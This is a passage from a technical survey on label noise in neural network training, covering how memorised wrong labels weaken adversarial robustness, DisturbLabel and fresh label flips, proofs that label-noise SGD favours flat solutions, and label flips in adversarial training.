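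These results were published as curves, but Paleka and Sanyal give two points from the DenseNet121 plot. With 10% label noise, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.004 produced an adversarial error of 80%. With 70% noise, a limit of 0.001 produced the same error. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so these changes are far too small to see.

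The 10% figure is more informative than the 70% one, because a network that has memorised 70% label noise makes many mistakes on clean images, and these also count towards its adversarial error. Even at 10%, the noise accounts for only part of the 80% adversarial error, since networks trained on correct labels are also vulnerable to attack. Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

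### A theorem about memorised errors

Paleka and Sanyal proved that the effect must appear in any classifier that interpolates noisy data, given enough training examples. They define adversarial risk as the probability that a random input has a point within the attack size that the classifier labels differently from the input's true class. Their theorem concerns two classes and random flips. If the number of training examples m satisfies

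m ≥ (8N/(u·e))·log(2N/d),

then, with probability at least 1 − d, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least u/4.

Here e is the noise rate and log is the natural logarithm. The theorem applies to any region of the input space the user chooses, and u is the probability that an input falls in that region. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls needed to cover the region, where each ball has a radius of half the attack size. A ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a centre, so it is a cube under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for image attacks.

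The proof shows that most inputs of one class have a mislabelled training example nearby:

1. Cover the region with N balls. Any two points in the same ball are at most one attack size apart, so an attacker can move an input to any other point in its ball.
2. Take the more common class in the region, which holds at least half of the probability u. Ignore every ball that contains less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold less than half of it, and the remaining balls hold more than half.
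3. A training example from this class lands in a given remaining ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least e/(2N). With enough examples, every remaining ball almost certainly contains at least one mislabelled example.
4. The classifier fits that wrong label, so an attacker can move any input of this class in the ball to a point where the classifier is wrong. These inputs make up at least half of a half of u, which gives u/4.

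An earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues assumed that the data lies in dense balls that each contain only one class. Paleka and Sanyal doubted that real image datasets look like this, and their version of the theorem doesn't need the assumption.

Suppose that inputs are single numbers between 0 and 1 and the attack size is 0.1. Each ball is an interval of length 0.1, so N = 10. The region is the whole interval, so u = 1. With d = 0.05 and a noise rate of 10%, the required sample is

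(8 × 10/0.1) × log(20/0.05) = 800 × 5.99 ≈ 4,800.

At a noise rate of 1%, it is ten times larger, about 48,000. In both cases, with 95% probability, an attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of inputs, whatever classifier the developer used.

These numbers are conservative because the theorem has to cover every possible distribution of inputs. If the inputs are evenly spread, 200 examples at 10% noise are expected to contain 20 wrong labels, and on average about 97% of the interval lies within 0.1 of one of them. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of robustness here because a classifier that is wrong only at those 20 exact points makes no errors on ordinary test inputs, even though almost every input is open to attack.

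### Why the theorem doesn't explain the experiments

The covering number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With an attack size of 0.2, covering each pixel's range takes five intervals, so covering all combinations takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or roughly 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal's own rough estimate of the required sample is larger, at 10⁷⁸⁴, but the networks in the experiments became vulnerable after training on about 50,000 images.

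Choosing a smaller region can greatly reduce the number of examples the theorem requires. Suppose 20% of all inputs fall in a cluster so tight that one ball covers it. Then N = 1 and u = 0.2, and about 1,500 examples at 10% noise guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 5%. This guarantee is weaker, but the sample size is realistic, so the theorem may be relevant in practice to datasets with many near-duplicates.

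Real images might also vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, which would shrink the covering number. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against the two DenseNet121 results. If the data effectively had k dimensions, the required sample would be proportional to 1/(e·sᵏ), where e is the noise rate and s is the attack size. Both results have the same training set and adversarial error, so e·sᵏ should be equal for both. Cutting the attack size by a factor of four took seven times as much noise, so 4ᵏ = 7 and k is about 1.4, which is implausibly low for CIFAR-10 photographs.

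A better proof of the same kind can't close the gap either. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere and the classifier described above, which is wrong only at the mislabelled points, fits every wrong label with almost no adversarial risk. Random points on such a sphere are so far apart that hardly any test input can be perturbed into a training example. This holds for up to 1.01ᴰ training examples in D dimensions, which is about 19 trillion for D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem is therefore close to the best possible without further assumptions about the data or the classifier.

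The observed harm must then come partly from how networks learn. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a real network fits wrong labels by bending its decision boundary in directions where the data barely varies, rather than by changing its answer at single points. They illustrate this with points on a horizontal line in a plane. To fit one wrong label, a classifier could change its answer only at that point on the line. Or it could assign the wrong label to a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at that point and whose wide head lies just above the line. Both fit the training set and classify ordinary inputs correctly, since those all lie on the line. But the T shape lets an attacker push any input under the head upwards into the wrong class.

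They found similar behaviour in a very small experiment. They drew 50 points in three dimensions, with hardly any variation in the third, flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted every label. Within the plane of the data, only small circles around the mislabelled points were vulnerable to attack. When they moved points by 0.04 in the third direction, the network assigned almost the entire plane to one class, so nearly every point of the other class was vulnerable. Three repetitions gave the same result, and networks trained on the clean labels did not show the effect to the same degree.

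That is suggestive, but 50 points in three dimensions are far simpler than a set of photographs. Paleka and Sanyal present the T shape as an illustration, not as the exact mechanism. They conjecture, but do not prove, that for networks with one hidden layer the required sample size grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions and the size of the network.

### Random, malicious and human errors

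Clean accuracy depends heavily on whether label errors are concentrated in one class or scattered. Adversarial risk is different, because an attacker who wants to expose as many inputs as possible will spread the wrong labels out so that most inputs have one nearby, and random noise already does roughly the same.

Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform label noise is "almost as harmful as poisoning". They compared uniform random flips with a poisoner who adds mislabelled examples at the most damaging positions, at the same noise rate. Random flips produce at least half of the poisoner's adversarial risk, provided that the attack size at test time is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

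The conclusion is weaker in practice than it sounds, because random flips need a much larger dataset to guarantee comparable harm. Suppose a poisoner controls 1,000 of 10,000 training examples and achieves an adversarial risk of 80%. For random flips to guarantee a risk of 40% with 95% probability, the paper's formula requires about 250,000 examples, of which 25,000 have wrong labels. The result shows that random noise does harm of the same general order once the dataset is large, but it doesn't show that 1,000 random flips are nearly as bad as 1,000 chosen ones.

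Human labelling errors harm robustness much less than uniform random noise does. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each image's label was the majority vote of three people. About 9% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet34 networks to fit all of these labels, then did the same with uniform noise at the same rates and with the original labels. Under a PGD attack, uniform noise led to higher adversarial error than human noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

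Their explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual images. Within each CIFAR-10 class, the mislabelled images had a higher average memorisation score than the class as a whole. This score measures how much worse a model does on an image when that image is left out of training, so it is high for images that resemble no others. An error on an unusual image exposes few test inputs because few lie near it.

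To see how large the difference can be in a simplified case, suppose half of all inputs are split evenly among 10 common groups and the other half among 10,000 rare ones. A wrong label in a common group can make up to 5% of all inputs vulnerable, and one in a rare group at most 0.005%. Paleka and Sanyal proved a result of this type, in which uniform noise makes every interpolating classifier vulnerable, but an almost fully robust one can exist if the noise is confined to the rare groups. A simpler cause may also contribute. An image that people mislabel often looks like the wrong class, so the network may not have to distort its decision boundary much to fit the label.

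This is a problem for developers who inject label noise, because symmetric noise mislabels typical images as often as unusual ones. A network that tolerates a 9% rate of accidental errors may not tolerate random flips at the same rate.

### Noisier labels and less robust image features

To memorise a mislabelled photograph, a network has to rely on something that distinguishes that photograph from correctly labelled ones of the same kind. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) offers some evidence about what networks use. In any image, low spatial frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while high ones carry fine texture and sharp edges. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a small disturbance tends to swamp the high frequencies first, and low-frequency features are usually more robust.

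Luo divided the frequencies in images into eight bands and measured how much each band contributed to a network's predictions, by removing bands in every possible combination and averaging the effect of adding a given band back. Networks trained on ImageNet relied on some bands much more than others, whereas untrained networks used all bands about equally. Among trained networks, those that scored higher on a measure of reliance on low frequencies tended to have smaller errors under both image corruption and adversarial attack.

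Luo trained three networks (GoogLeNet, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2) for 120 epochs on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, using a clean training set and versions in which 20% to 100% of the images had random labels. In all three networks, the contributions of the frequency bands became more even as the label noise increased, which means the networks lost their preference for the more robust low frequencies.

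This fits the idea that networks memorise errors through small details, but the evidence is indirect because Luo measured the features that the networks used in this experiment, not their error under attack. The trend may also partly reflect networks learning less about the objects. Labels that are 100% random contain no information about the objects, so a network trained on them should look more like an untrained one. Low frequencies aren't always safe, since Luo notes that attackers can also fool networks by altering low frequencies alone.

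### The network has to fit the wrong labels

The theorem depends on interpolation, meaning that the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. A mislabelled example helps an attacker only if the classifier gives the wrong answer at that point. If it gives the correct answer, the last step of the proof fails.

Sanyal and colleagues constructed a problem in which the type of classifier determines how much label noise harms robustness. The inputs lie close to whole numbers on a line, and the correct class depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A classifier that uses only those digits must give the same answer for all inputs near the same number. It can't fit isolated wrong labels, so it follows the majority label, and with enough data it makes no errors on clean inputs or under small attacks. A classifier that divides the line into arbitrary intervals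 can fit each wrong label with its own small interval. Trained on the same noisy data, it can also reach zero error on clean inputs, but once it fits all the noisy labels its adversarial error is at least 10%.

The length of training matters for the same reason. In the two-image MNIST task, the network had learned the correctly labelled examples by iteration 20, but not the wrongly labelled ones. Attacks succeeded far less often at that point than at iteration 160, when it had fitted everything. Stopping early avoids much of the damage and shortens the run. It is also easier with deliberate noise than with accidental errors, because the developer knows which labels are wrong and can watch for when the network starts to fit them. Alternatively, a developer can draw new flips at every step, which leaves no stable error to memorise, or use adversarial training, which tends to resist fitting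 wrong labels.

Avoiding memorisation can itself reduce clean accuracy. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare kind of cat is hard to distinguish from a labelling error during training, because nothing else in the training set supports its label. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a network which memorises such photographs does better on similar test images. Training that prevents the network from fitting isolated wrong labels will probably also prevent it from learning some of these rare but correct cases.

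## Labels flipped afresh during ordinary training

Flipping labels afresh at every training step leaves a network no fixed errors to memorise. In several experiments, a moderate amount of this noise raised test accuracy. Theorists attribute the gain mainly to the random variation that the flips add to the gradient, which moves the network's weights towards some solutions rather than others.

### DisturbLabel

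Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced *DisturbLabel*, a method that trains image networks with some deliberately wrong labels. At every step, each image in the current batch has probability α of getting a new label, drawn uniformly from all C classes. The algorithm then computes the gradient and updates the weights as usual. It keeps the original labels and starts from them again at the next step.

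With ten classes, α = 20% makes only 18% of the labels wrong, because the draw can return the correct class. Xie and colleagues used α = 20% on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 10% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100 they drew replacements from ten classes instead of all 100.

They compared the method with Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network during training. They also combined the two, halving α to avoid too much noise. LeNet is a small convolutional network and BigNet is a larger one. The table gives test error in per cent, without data augmentation.

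| Data and network | Neither | DisturbLabel | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| MNIST, BigNet | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.93 | 3.69 | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| SVHN, BigNet | 2.87 | 2.28 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 22.50 | 20.26 | 19.42 | 19.18 |
| CIFAR-10, BigNet | 11.23 | 9.82 | 9.69 | 9.45 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 56.72 | 51.83 | 49.08 | 48.72 |
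| CIFAR-100, BigNet | 39.54 | 34.81 | 33.30 | 32.99 |

DisturbLabel lowered the error in every row, but Dropout alone did better in seven of the eight. Adding DisturbLabel to Dropout helped only slightly. For BigNet on CIFAR-10, the difference is 24 images out of 10,000, and Xie and colleagues report no margins of error. On ImageNet, with α = 5%, the error of AlexNet, an early large image network, fell from 43.1% to 42.8%. They also lowered the Dropout rate in that run from 0.5 to 0.43, so the gain may not be due to the label noise alone.

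The method helped most when data was scarce. With 600 MNIST training images, LeNet's error fell from 10.92% to 6.38%, and with 6,000 it fell from 2.83% to 1.89%. Without the noise, the network soon fitted these small training sets perfectly.

At α = 50%, training slowed down and accuracy was lower than with less noise. Yet LeNet trained on MNIST at α = 90% had a test error under 2%, with 81% of the labels wrong at any step. Each image's correct label still came up about twice as often as any one wrong label. Fixed noise at a rate of only 0.4 did far more damage to Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network.

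A more recent experiment produced a gain of similar size. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and flipped labels afresh at rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5% over training without flips. They didn't use weight decay or momentum (which carries part of each step into the next), and the gain might be smaller with these standard additions.

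The main extra work is tuning the noise rate, because the best rate depends on what other regularisation the developer uses. On MNIST, noise rates of α = 10% and α = 20% gave similar results without Dropout, but with Dropout, 20% was much worse than 10%.

### Fresh and fixed flips on the same X-rays

Gündel and Maier (2019), in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, compared fresh and fixed noise directly. They fine-tuned a pre-trained 121-layer DenseNet to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using 70% of 800 images for training and 20% for testing. In some runs they flipped labels once before training, and in others they flipped them anew in each epoch.

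The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with tuberculosis above a random one without it. Training on the original labels gave an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Flip probability | Fixed flips | Fresh flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 0.835 | 0.917 |
| 0.3 | 0.809 | 0.888 |
| 0.4 | 0.791 | 0.905 |
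| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.639 |
| 0.6 | – | 0.475 |

Up to a flip probability of 0.4, fresh flips did much less damage than fixed ones, but training with them never beat training on the original labels. In the DisturbLabel results, by contrast, fresh noise improved on clean training. One possible reason for the difference is that Gündel and Maier ended each run when validation accuracy stopped improving, which already limits overfitting.

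Small differences in the table mean little because the test set has only about 160 images and AUC under fresh flips rises and falls as the noise increases. The 0.775 for fixed flips at a probability of 0.5 is odd, because labels flipped that often contain no information about the disease in a two-class task. Gündel and Maier chose the best epoch using a validation set with correct labels, which may have raised this result. Alternatively, they may have flipped fewer than half of the labels.

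Training lasted 18 epochs on average, too few for fresh noise to average out for every image. With a flip probability of 0.4, about one image in seven has the wrong label in more than half of 18 epochs, compared with four in ten under fixed noise.

Gündel and Maier mainly wanted to improve training on datasets that already contain errors. When 30% of the labels were wrong from the start, flipping each label with probability 0.25 in each epoch raised the AUC from 0.809 to 0.918.

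### The same average as label smoothing

On average, fresh symmetric flips have the same effect on the loss as label smoothing, which trains on a fixed mixture of the correct label and the other classes. The cross-entropy loss for one image is

−Σ y_c log p_c,

where p_c is the network's probability for class c, and y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the rest. This formula is linear in the label, so averaging over random labels simply replaces each y_c by the probability that class c appears on the label. With ten classes and α = 10%, that is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. The average gradient is therefore also the same as with smoothed labels.

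Smoothing and flipping produce very different individual gradients. Suppose the network already outputs 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient with respect to a class's raw score is the network's probability minus the label. With smoothing, the gradient for the correct class is 0.91 − 0.91 = 0, and the weights stop changing. With flips, it is −0.09 in 91% of steps and +0.91 in the other 9%. These values average zero, but their standard deviation is about 0.29, so the weights keep changing.

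Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with smoothed labels and with DisturbLabel. Smoothed labels gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, while DisturbLabel clearly improved on it. The benefit in their experiments must therefore come from the variation around the average gradient. However, Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which label smoothing improved test performance.

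### How random variation selects flat solutions

A network with two weights, u and v, and output f(x) = uvx illustrates the effect of this variation. Suppose its only training example has input 1 and label 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits that example perfectly, including (4, 0.25) and (1, 1).

These solutions differ in how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Curvature here means the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. For the loss ½(uv − 1)², the curvature at a perfect fit is u² + v², which is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to v changes the output by 0.4 at (4, 0.25) but only 0.1 at (1, 1). Solutions with low curvature are called flat, and those with high curvature are called sharp.

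Now add fresh noise to the label, so that at each step it is 1 + s or 1 − s with equal probability. If r is the difference between the output and the noisy label and η is the learning rate (the size of the steps), gradient descent changes the weights to

u − ηrv and v − ηru.

Squaring both and subtracting gives the new imbalance between them:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

For small steps, the imbalance therefore shrinks whenever r isn't zero. Without label noise, r falls to zero once the weights fit the label, and the imbalance stops changing, so if training reaches (4, 0.25), it stays there. With label noise, r keeps jumping between values near s and −s, so the imbalance continues to shrink while uv stays close to 1. The weights drift along the curve of good fits from (4, 0.25) towards (1, 1), where the imbalance is zero.

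The drift is slow because its speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.5, each step removes about 0.0025% of the imbalance, and removing 99% of it takes roughly 180,000 steps. Halving the learning rate would quadruple the number of steps.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses two-factor models of this kind. If training took infinitely small steps, the imbalance would never change, but steps of finite size shrink it. Hofmann finds that persistent label noise draws the weights towards the balanced solution, even at learning rates where training without noise would just settle.

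Moving to a flatter solution has no practical benefit in this tiny network, because (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) give the same prediction for every input. Flatness can help test accuracy only in larger networks, where different perfect fits to the training data give different predictions on new data.

### Proofs for larger networks

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, extended the argument to networks of any width and depth. They considered stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from randomly chosen examples, with squared error and fresh noise added to each label. A perfect fit is stable under this noise only if small moves to other perfect fits can't reduce the quantity

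(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) contains the slopes of the output for training example i with respect to all the weights. In the two-weight network, this quantity is u² + v².

The intuition is similar to the two-weight case. Label noise shakes the weights in every direction that affects the training predictions, and the loss pulls them back. A large network also has many directions that leave those predictions unchanged, so the loss doesn't pull the weights back along them. The shaking adds a small average push in these directions, always towards smaller slopes, and the pushes accumulate over many steps.

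In some of their experiments, the choice of solution does change the predictions. In one, SGD had to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, meaning it is built from five independent patterns, out of 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without noise but fell to zero with it, although this took much longer, with the time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. In another, two-layer networks fitted 12 points on a plane. The fitted curve depended heavily on the initial weights without noise, whereas training with noise settled on simple curves made of nearly straight segments. The effect disappears if only one layer of weights is trainable.

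Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that this proof covers only a tiny movement of the weights, too small to affect a model's predictions. They prove a result about longer training. Starting near a perfect fit, SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

training loss + λR, with λ = ηs²/B,

where s is the standard deviation of the label noise, B is the batch size and R is a penalty on sharpness. A stationary point is one where the slope of this sum is zero. Doubling the batch size halves the penalty, and doubling s quadruples it.

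For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the curvature. At larger learning rates, the penalty on sharp directions is more than proportional to their curvature, because each direction with curvature h contributes −log(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to R. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, R is about 8.1 at (4, 0.25), where a quarter of the curvature is 4.0. At (1, 1), R is 0.53 and a quarter of the curvature is 0.50.

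The theorem covers general smooth models, and Damian and colleagues extend it from squared error to classification. But training may take very many steps to get near a stationary point, which need not be the flattest solution available. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by approximating SGD as a continuous random process. There too, the regularisation is proportional to the network's average squared slope with respect to its weights.

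### Learning the signal instead of the noise

None of these proofs shows that flatter solutions are more accurate in general. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a direct gain in test accuracy, but only for an artificial classification task.

Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The other contains Gaussian noise independent of the label. A network can fit the training set by learning μ or by memorising each example's noise, but only learning μ works on new inputs.

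The signal-to-noise ratio is the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise patch. The theorem covers weak signals, where this ratio is at most about 1/√n for n training examples. With 400 examples, the signal would be at most about a twentieth as long as the noise.

Huang and colleagues train a network with one trainable layer of m filters, which it applies to both patches. Before every step of gradient descent, the algorithm flips each label independently with probability p, then computes the gradient over the whole training set. Nothing else changes. They prove that, with high probability:

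- Standard gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired, but test error remains at least 0.24. Guessing gives 0.5.
- With flips, training loss stays well above zero, but at some point in training the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. This vanishes when d is much larger than n².

At the start of training, the network learns the signal and memorises the noise at the same time, and both grow exponentially. The ratio of the signal's growth rate to that of memorisation is proportional to n times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. If this product is small, memorisation grows faster, and standard gradient descent fits every label by memorising noise. The loss and its gradients then shrink towards zero, so the network never learns much of the signal.

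Flipping labels afresh during training stalls memorisation. Let z be the network's score in favour of an example's true label. Under the logistic loss that Huang and colleagues use, an unflipped label pushes z up with strength 1/(1 + eᶻ), and a flipped one pushes it down with strength 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). As the network becomes more confident in the true label, the first push weakens and the second strengthens. With a flip probability of p = 0.1, they balance on average at z ≈ 2.2, where the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9.

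Label smoothing has the same balance point, and gradient descent on smoothed labels could stop there before learning the signal. Label flips prevent it from stopping. Each memorised pattern depends on the label of a single example, so flipping that label reverses the pattern's growth. All examples share the signal, and most have the correct label at any given step. Huang and colleagues prove that memorisation then fluctuates around a constant level while the signal keeps growing until it dominates the predictions.

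The flip probability must lie between C·log d/√(mn) and 1/C, where C is again an unspecified constant, this time a large one. Below this range, the number of flips is too unpredictable for the proof to work, and above it the noise could outweigh the signal. Because C is unspecified, a developer can't use the proof to choose a rate.

Huang and colleagues' simulation falls outside these conditions. It uses 200 training examples, 2,000 numbers per patch, 20 filters and a flip probability of 0.1. The lower limit on the flip probability is about 0.12 even with C = 1, and the patches are too short, since n² is 40,000. Flipping labels still improved test accuracy, which rose steadily while the training loss hovered around 0.5. Standard gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but had poor test accuracy. Flip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 also helped in further simulations, so the benefit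 seems to extend beyond the theorem's conditions.

They also tested VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class. To weaken the signal, they added Gaussian noise to the high spatial frequencies of the images. They trained for 5,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.05. Every step used all the images, with 20% of the labels flipped afresh. At every level of image noise, test accuracy was higher with label flips than without, and the gap was widest when the image noise was strongest.

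This was a favourable setting for label noise. The training set was 2% of the usual size, and 5,000 epochs gave the model plenty of time to memorise it. Overfitting is severe under such conditions, as in the DisturbLabel experiments with 600 images, so almost any regularisation should help.

Huang and colleagues describe their method as free of computational overhead. Each step needs no extra computation, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation, an alternative that also suppresses memorisation, computes two gradients per step instead of one. However, they acknowledge that flipping labels requires more steps. Under their assumptions, the number of steps the flipping version takes to reach a low test error is proportional to the number standard gradient descent takes to fit the training set, divided by the product of n and the squared signal-to-noise ratio. If that product is 0.1, the flipping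 version takes on the order of ten times as many steps. The two end points aren't equivalent, because standard gradient descent still fails on the test data when it has fitted the training set.

### When label noise doesn't lead to flat solutions

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD minimises fluctuations in the gradient and has no inherent preference for flat solutions. By their argument, it reaches the flattest solution only when the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across all the network's outputs.

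They solved this exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. For a two-layer network that has to copy two independent inputs of unit variance to two outputs, the flattest perfect solution has a curvature of 8, and equal label noise on both outputs leads to that solution. If the noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, their formula gives a curvature of about 19, and at a hundred times, about 146.

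This happens because noise in an output's label affects the first layer through the second-layer weights for that output. The network can reduce the total fluctuation by making these weights small for the noisy output and large for the less noisy one, but the large weights make the loss sharp. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with ordinary multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification.

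When classes are equally common, symmetric flips come close to the even case because no class is noisier than another. Flips that depend on the class, or a dataset dominated by a few classes, could bias training toward sharper solutions.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different account, in which flatness plays a smaller part. They study two-layer linear networks with so many units that training can fit the data while hardly changing any individual weight. Networks in this state, known as the lazy regime, learn few useful features. In this analysis, label noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first-layer weights. The network leaves the lazy regime, and its units then align with the true solution. The shrinking works as in the two-weight example and takes time proportional to 1/(η²s²). The proof assumes squared error, random Gaussian inputs and a very small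 learning rate, so it applies to the ResNet-18 gain only by analogy.

Most of these proofs concern SGD, but developers usually train modern networks with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that, with label noise, SGD minimises the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, whereas Adam minimises the sum of their square roots. In the two-weight network, Adam's measure is |u| + |v|, which is 4.25 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), so both optimisers favour (1, 1).

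In other problems, Adam and SGD tend towards different solutions. When only a few input variables mattered, Adam recovered the correct solution from less data than SGD. It did no better than SGD at factorising matrices, where the goal is a solution of low rank instead of one with few non-zero weights. Developers who use Adam therefore can't assume that results for SGD will apply.

### Test accuracy and adversarial robustness

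These experiments reported error, loss or AUC on ordinary test data, and in some cases sharpness. None measured accuracy under adversarial attack. Xie and colleagues use "robust" to describe a network that overfits less, and Gündel and Maier use "robustness" to mean tolerance of wrong training labels.

Flatness doesn't imply adversarial robustness either, because it measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and an attacker changes the input. In the network f(x) = uvx, the slope with respect to the input is uv, which is 1 at both (u, v) = (4, 0.25) and (1, 1), so an attacker can change the output by the same amount in either case. Adding noise to the inputs, by contrast, penalises this slope directly.

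In larger networks, the slopes with respect to the first-layer weights are indirectly linked to the slope with respect to the input, because both depend on how strongly the output responds to the first layer's result. Reducing that response makes the network less sensitive to its input, as long as the first-layer weights don't grow to compensate. In the two-weight network, moving from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) lowers the response u from 4 to 1 but raises the first-layer weight v from 0.25 to 1, so the sensitivity to the input stays the same.

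Fresh flips should avoid the vulnerability that comes from memorising fixed wrong labels, but avoiding it isn't enough to make a network robust. Direct evidence on robust accuracy comes from experiments that add fresh flips to adversarial training.

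## Label noise injected into adversarial training

During a long run of adversarial training, a network's robustness peaks and then declines. Flipping a new set of labels in each epoch prevents most of the decline but raises the peak only slightly. The main evidence comes from *NoiLIn*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021, revised 2022). Simpler remedies work nearly as well, and researchers still disagree about why robustness declines.

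### The two steps of adversarial training

For every batch, adversarial training first searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most, within a size limit ε. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Together, the two steps aim to solve

min over the weights of the average over i of [max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of loss(f(x′), yᵢ)],

where xᵢ is a training image and yᵢ is its label. The label appears in both steps. In the attack step it determines which way to change the image, and in the learning step it is the target, so a developer can flip it in either step or in both.

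The usual search method is PGD, which repeatedly replaces the image x by

Π(x + a·sign(∇loss)).

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, a is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. Without Π, ten steps could move a pixel value by 20/255.

In a linear model, an attack can change the score far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score for the correct class is w·x, where x holds 3,072 pixel values and each weight in w is 0.01 or −0.01. The worst change of up to 8/255 per value moves every value by 8/255 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the score typically changes by only 0.017, about 55 times less, so random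 noise is a weak substitute for attacks in training.

### Robust overfitting

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes the typical pattern of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks at some epoch and then gradually falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The effect is more severe at a perturbation limit of 8/255 than at 2/255.

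Zhang and colleagues' baseline, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, follows this pattern. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 48.09% at the best checkpoint (saved copy of the network) to 43.30% at the last. Clean accuracy rose from 81.97% to 84.76% over the same period, so a developer who tested only on clean images would think the network was still improving.

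The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which weight penalties and two common types of data augmentation did no better. But robust and clean accuracy often peak at different epochs. In the ResNet-18 run, clean accuracy is 2.8 points lower at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy than at the last one.

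### Flipping labels in one step or both

Zhang and colleagues tested label flips in each step of adversarial training separately, drawing new symmetric noise for every batch. When they flipped labels only in the attack step, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, and both effects grew as the noise rate increased from 0.05 to 0.5.

A wrong label in the attack step of adversarial training misdirects the attack. If an image shows a cat but the attack step uses the label "truck", PGD changes the image so that the network gives "truck" a lower probability. That probability was already low, so the altered image is about as easy to classify as the original. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at each checkpoint of a training run. The loss against the correct labels was almost identical for images attacked with wrong labels and for unaltered images. A noise rate of 0.3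 in the attack step is thus roughly equivalent to leaving 30% of the images clean.

Flipping labels only in the learning step had the opposite effect on robustness. The attacks used correct labels, but the network learned from some wrong ones. Robust accuracy at the last epoch rose with the noise rate up to 0.3, the highest rate shown. Too much noise, especially early on, destabilised training or made it fail.

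When Zhang and colleagues used the same flipped labels in both steps, the results were similar, with slightly higher robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell as the noise rate rose, but at a rate of 0.1 it ended close to that of ordinary adversarial training. Flipping different images in the two steps slightly reduced robustness.

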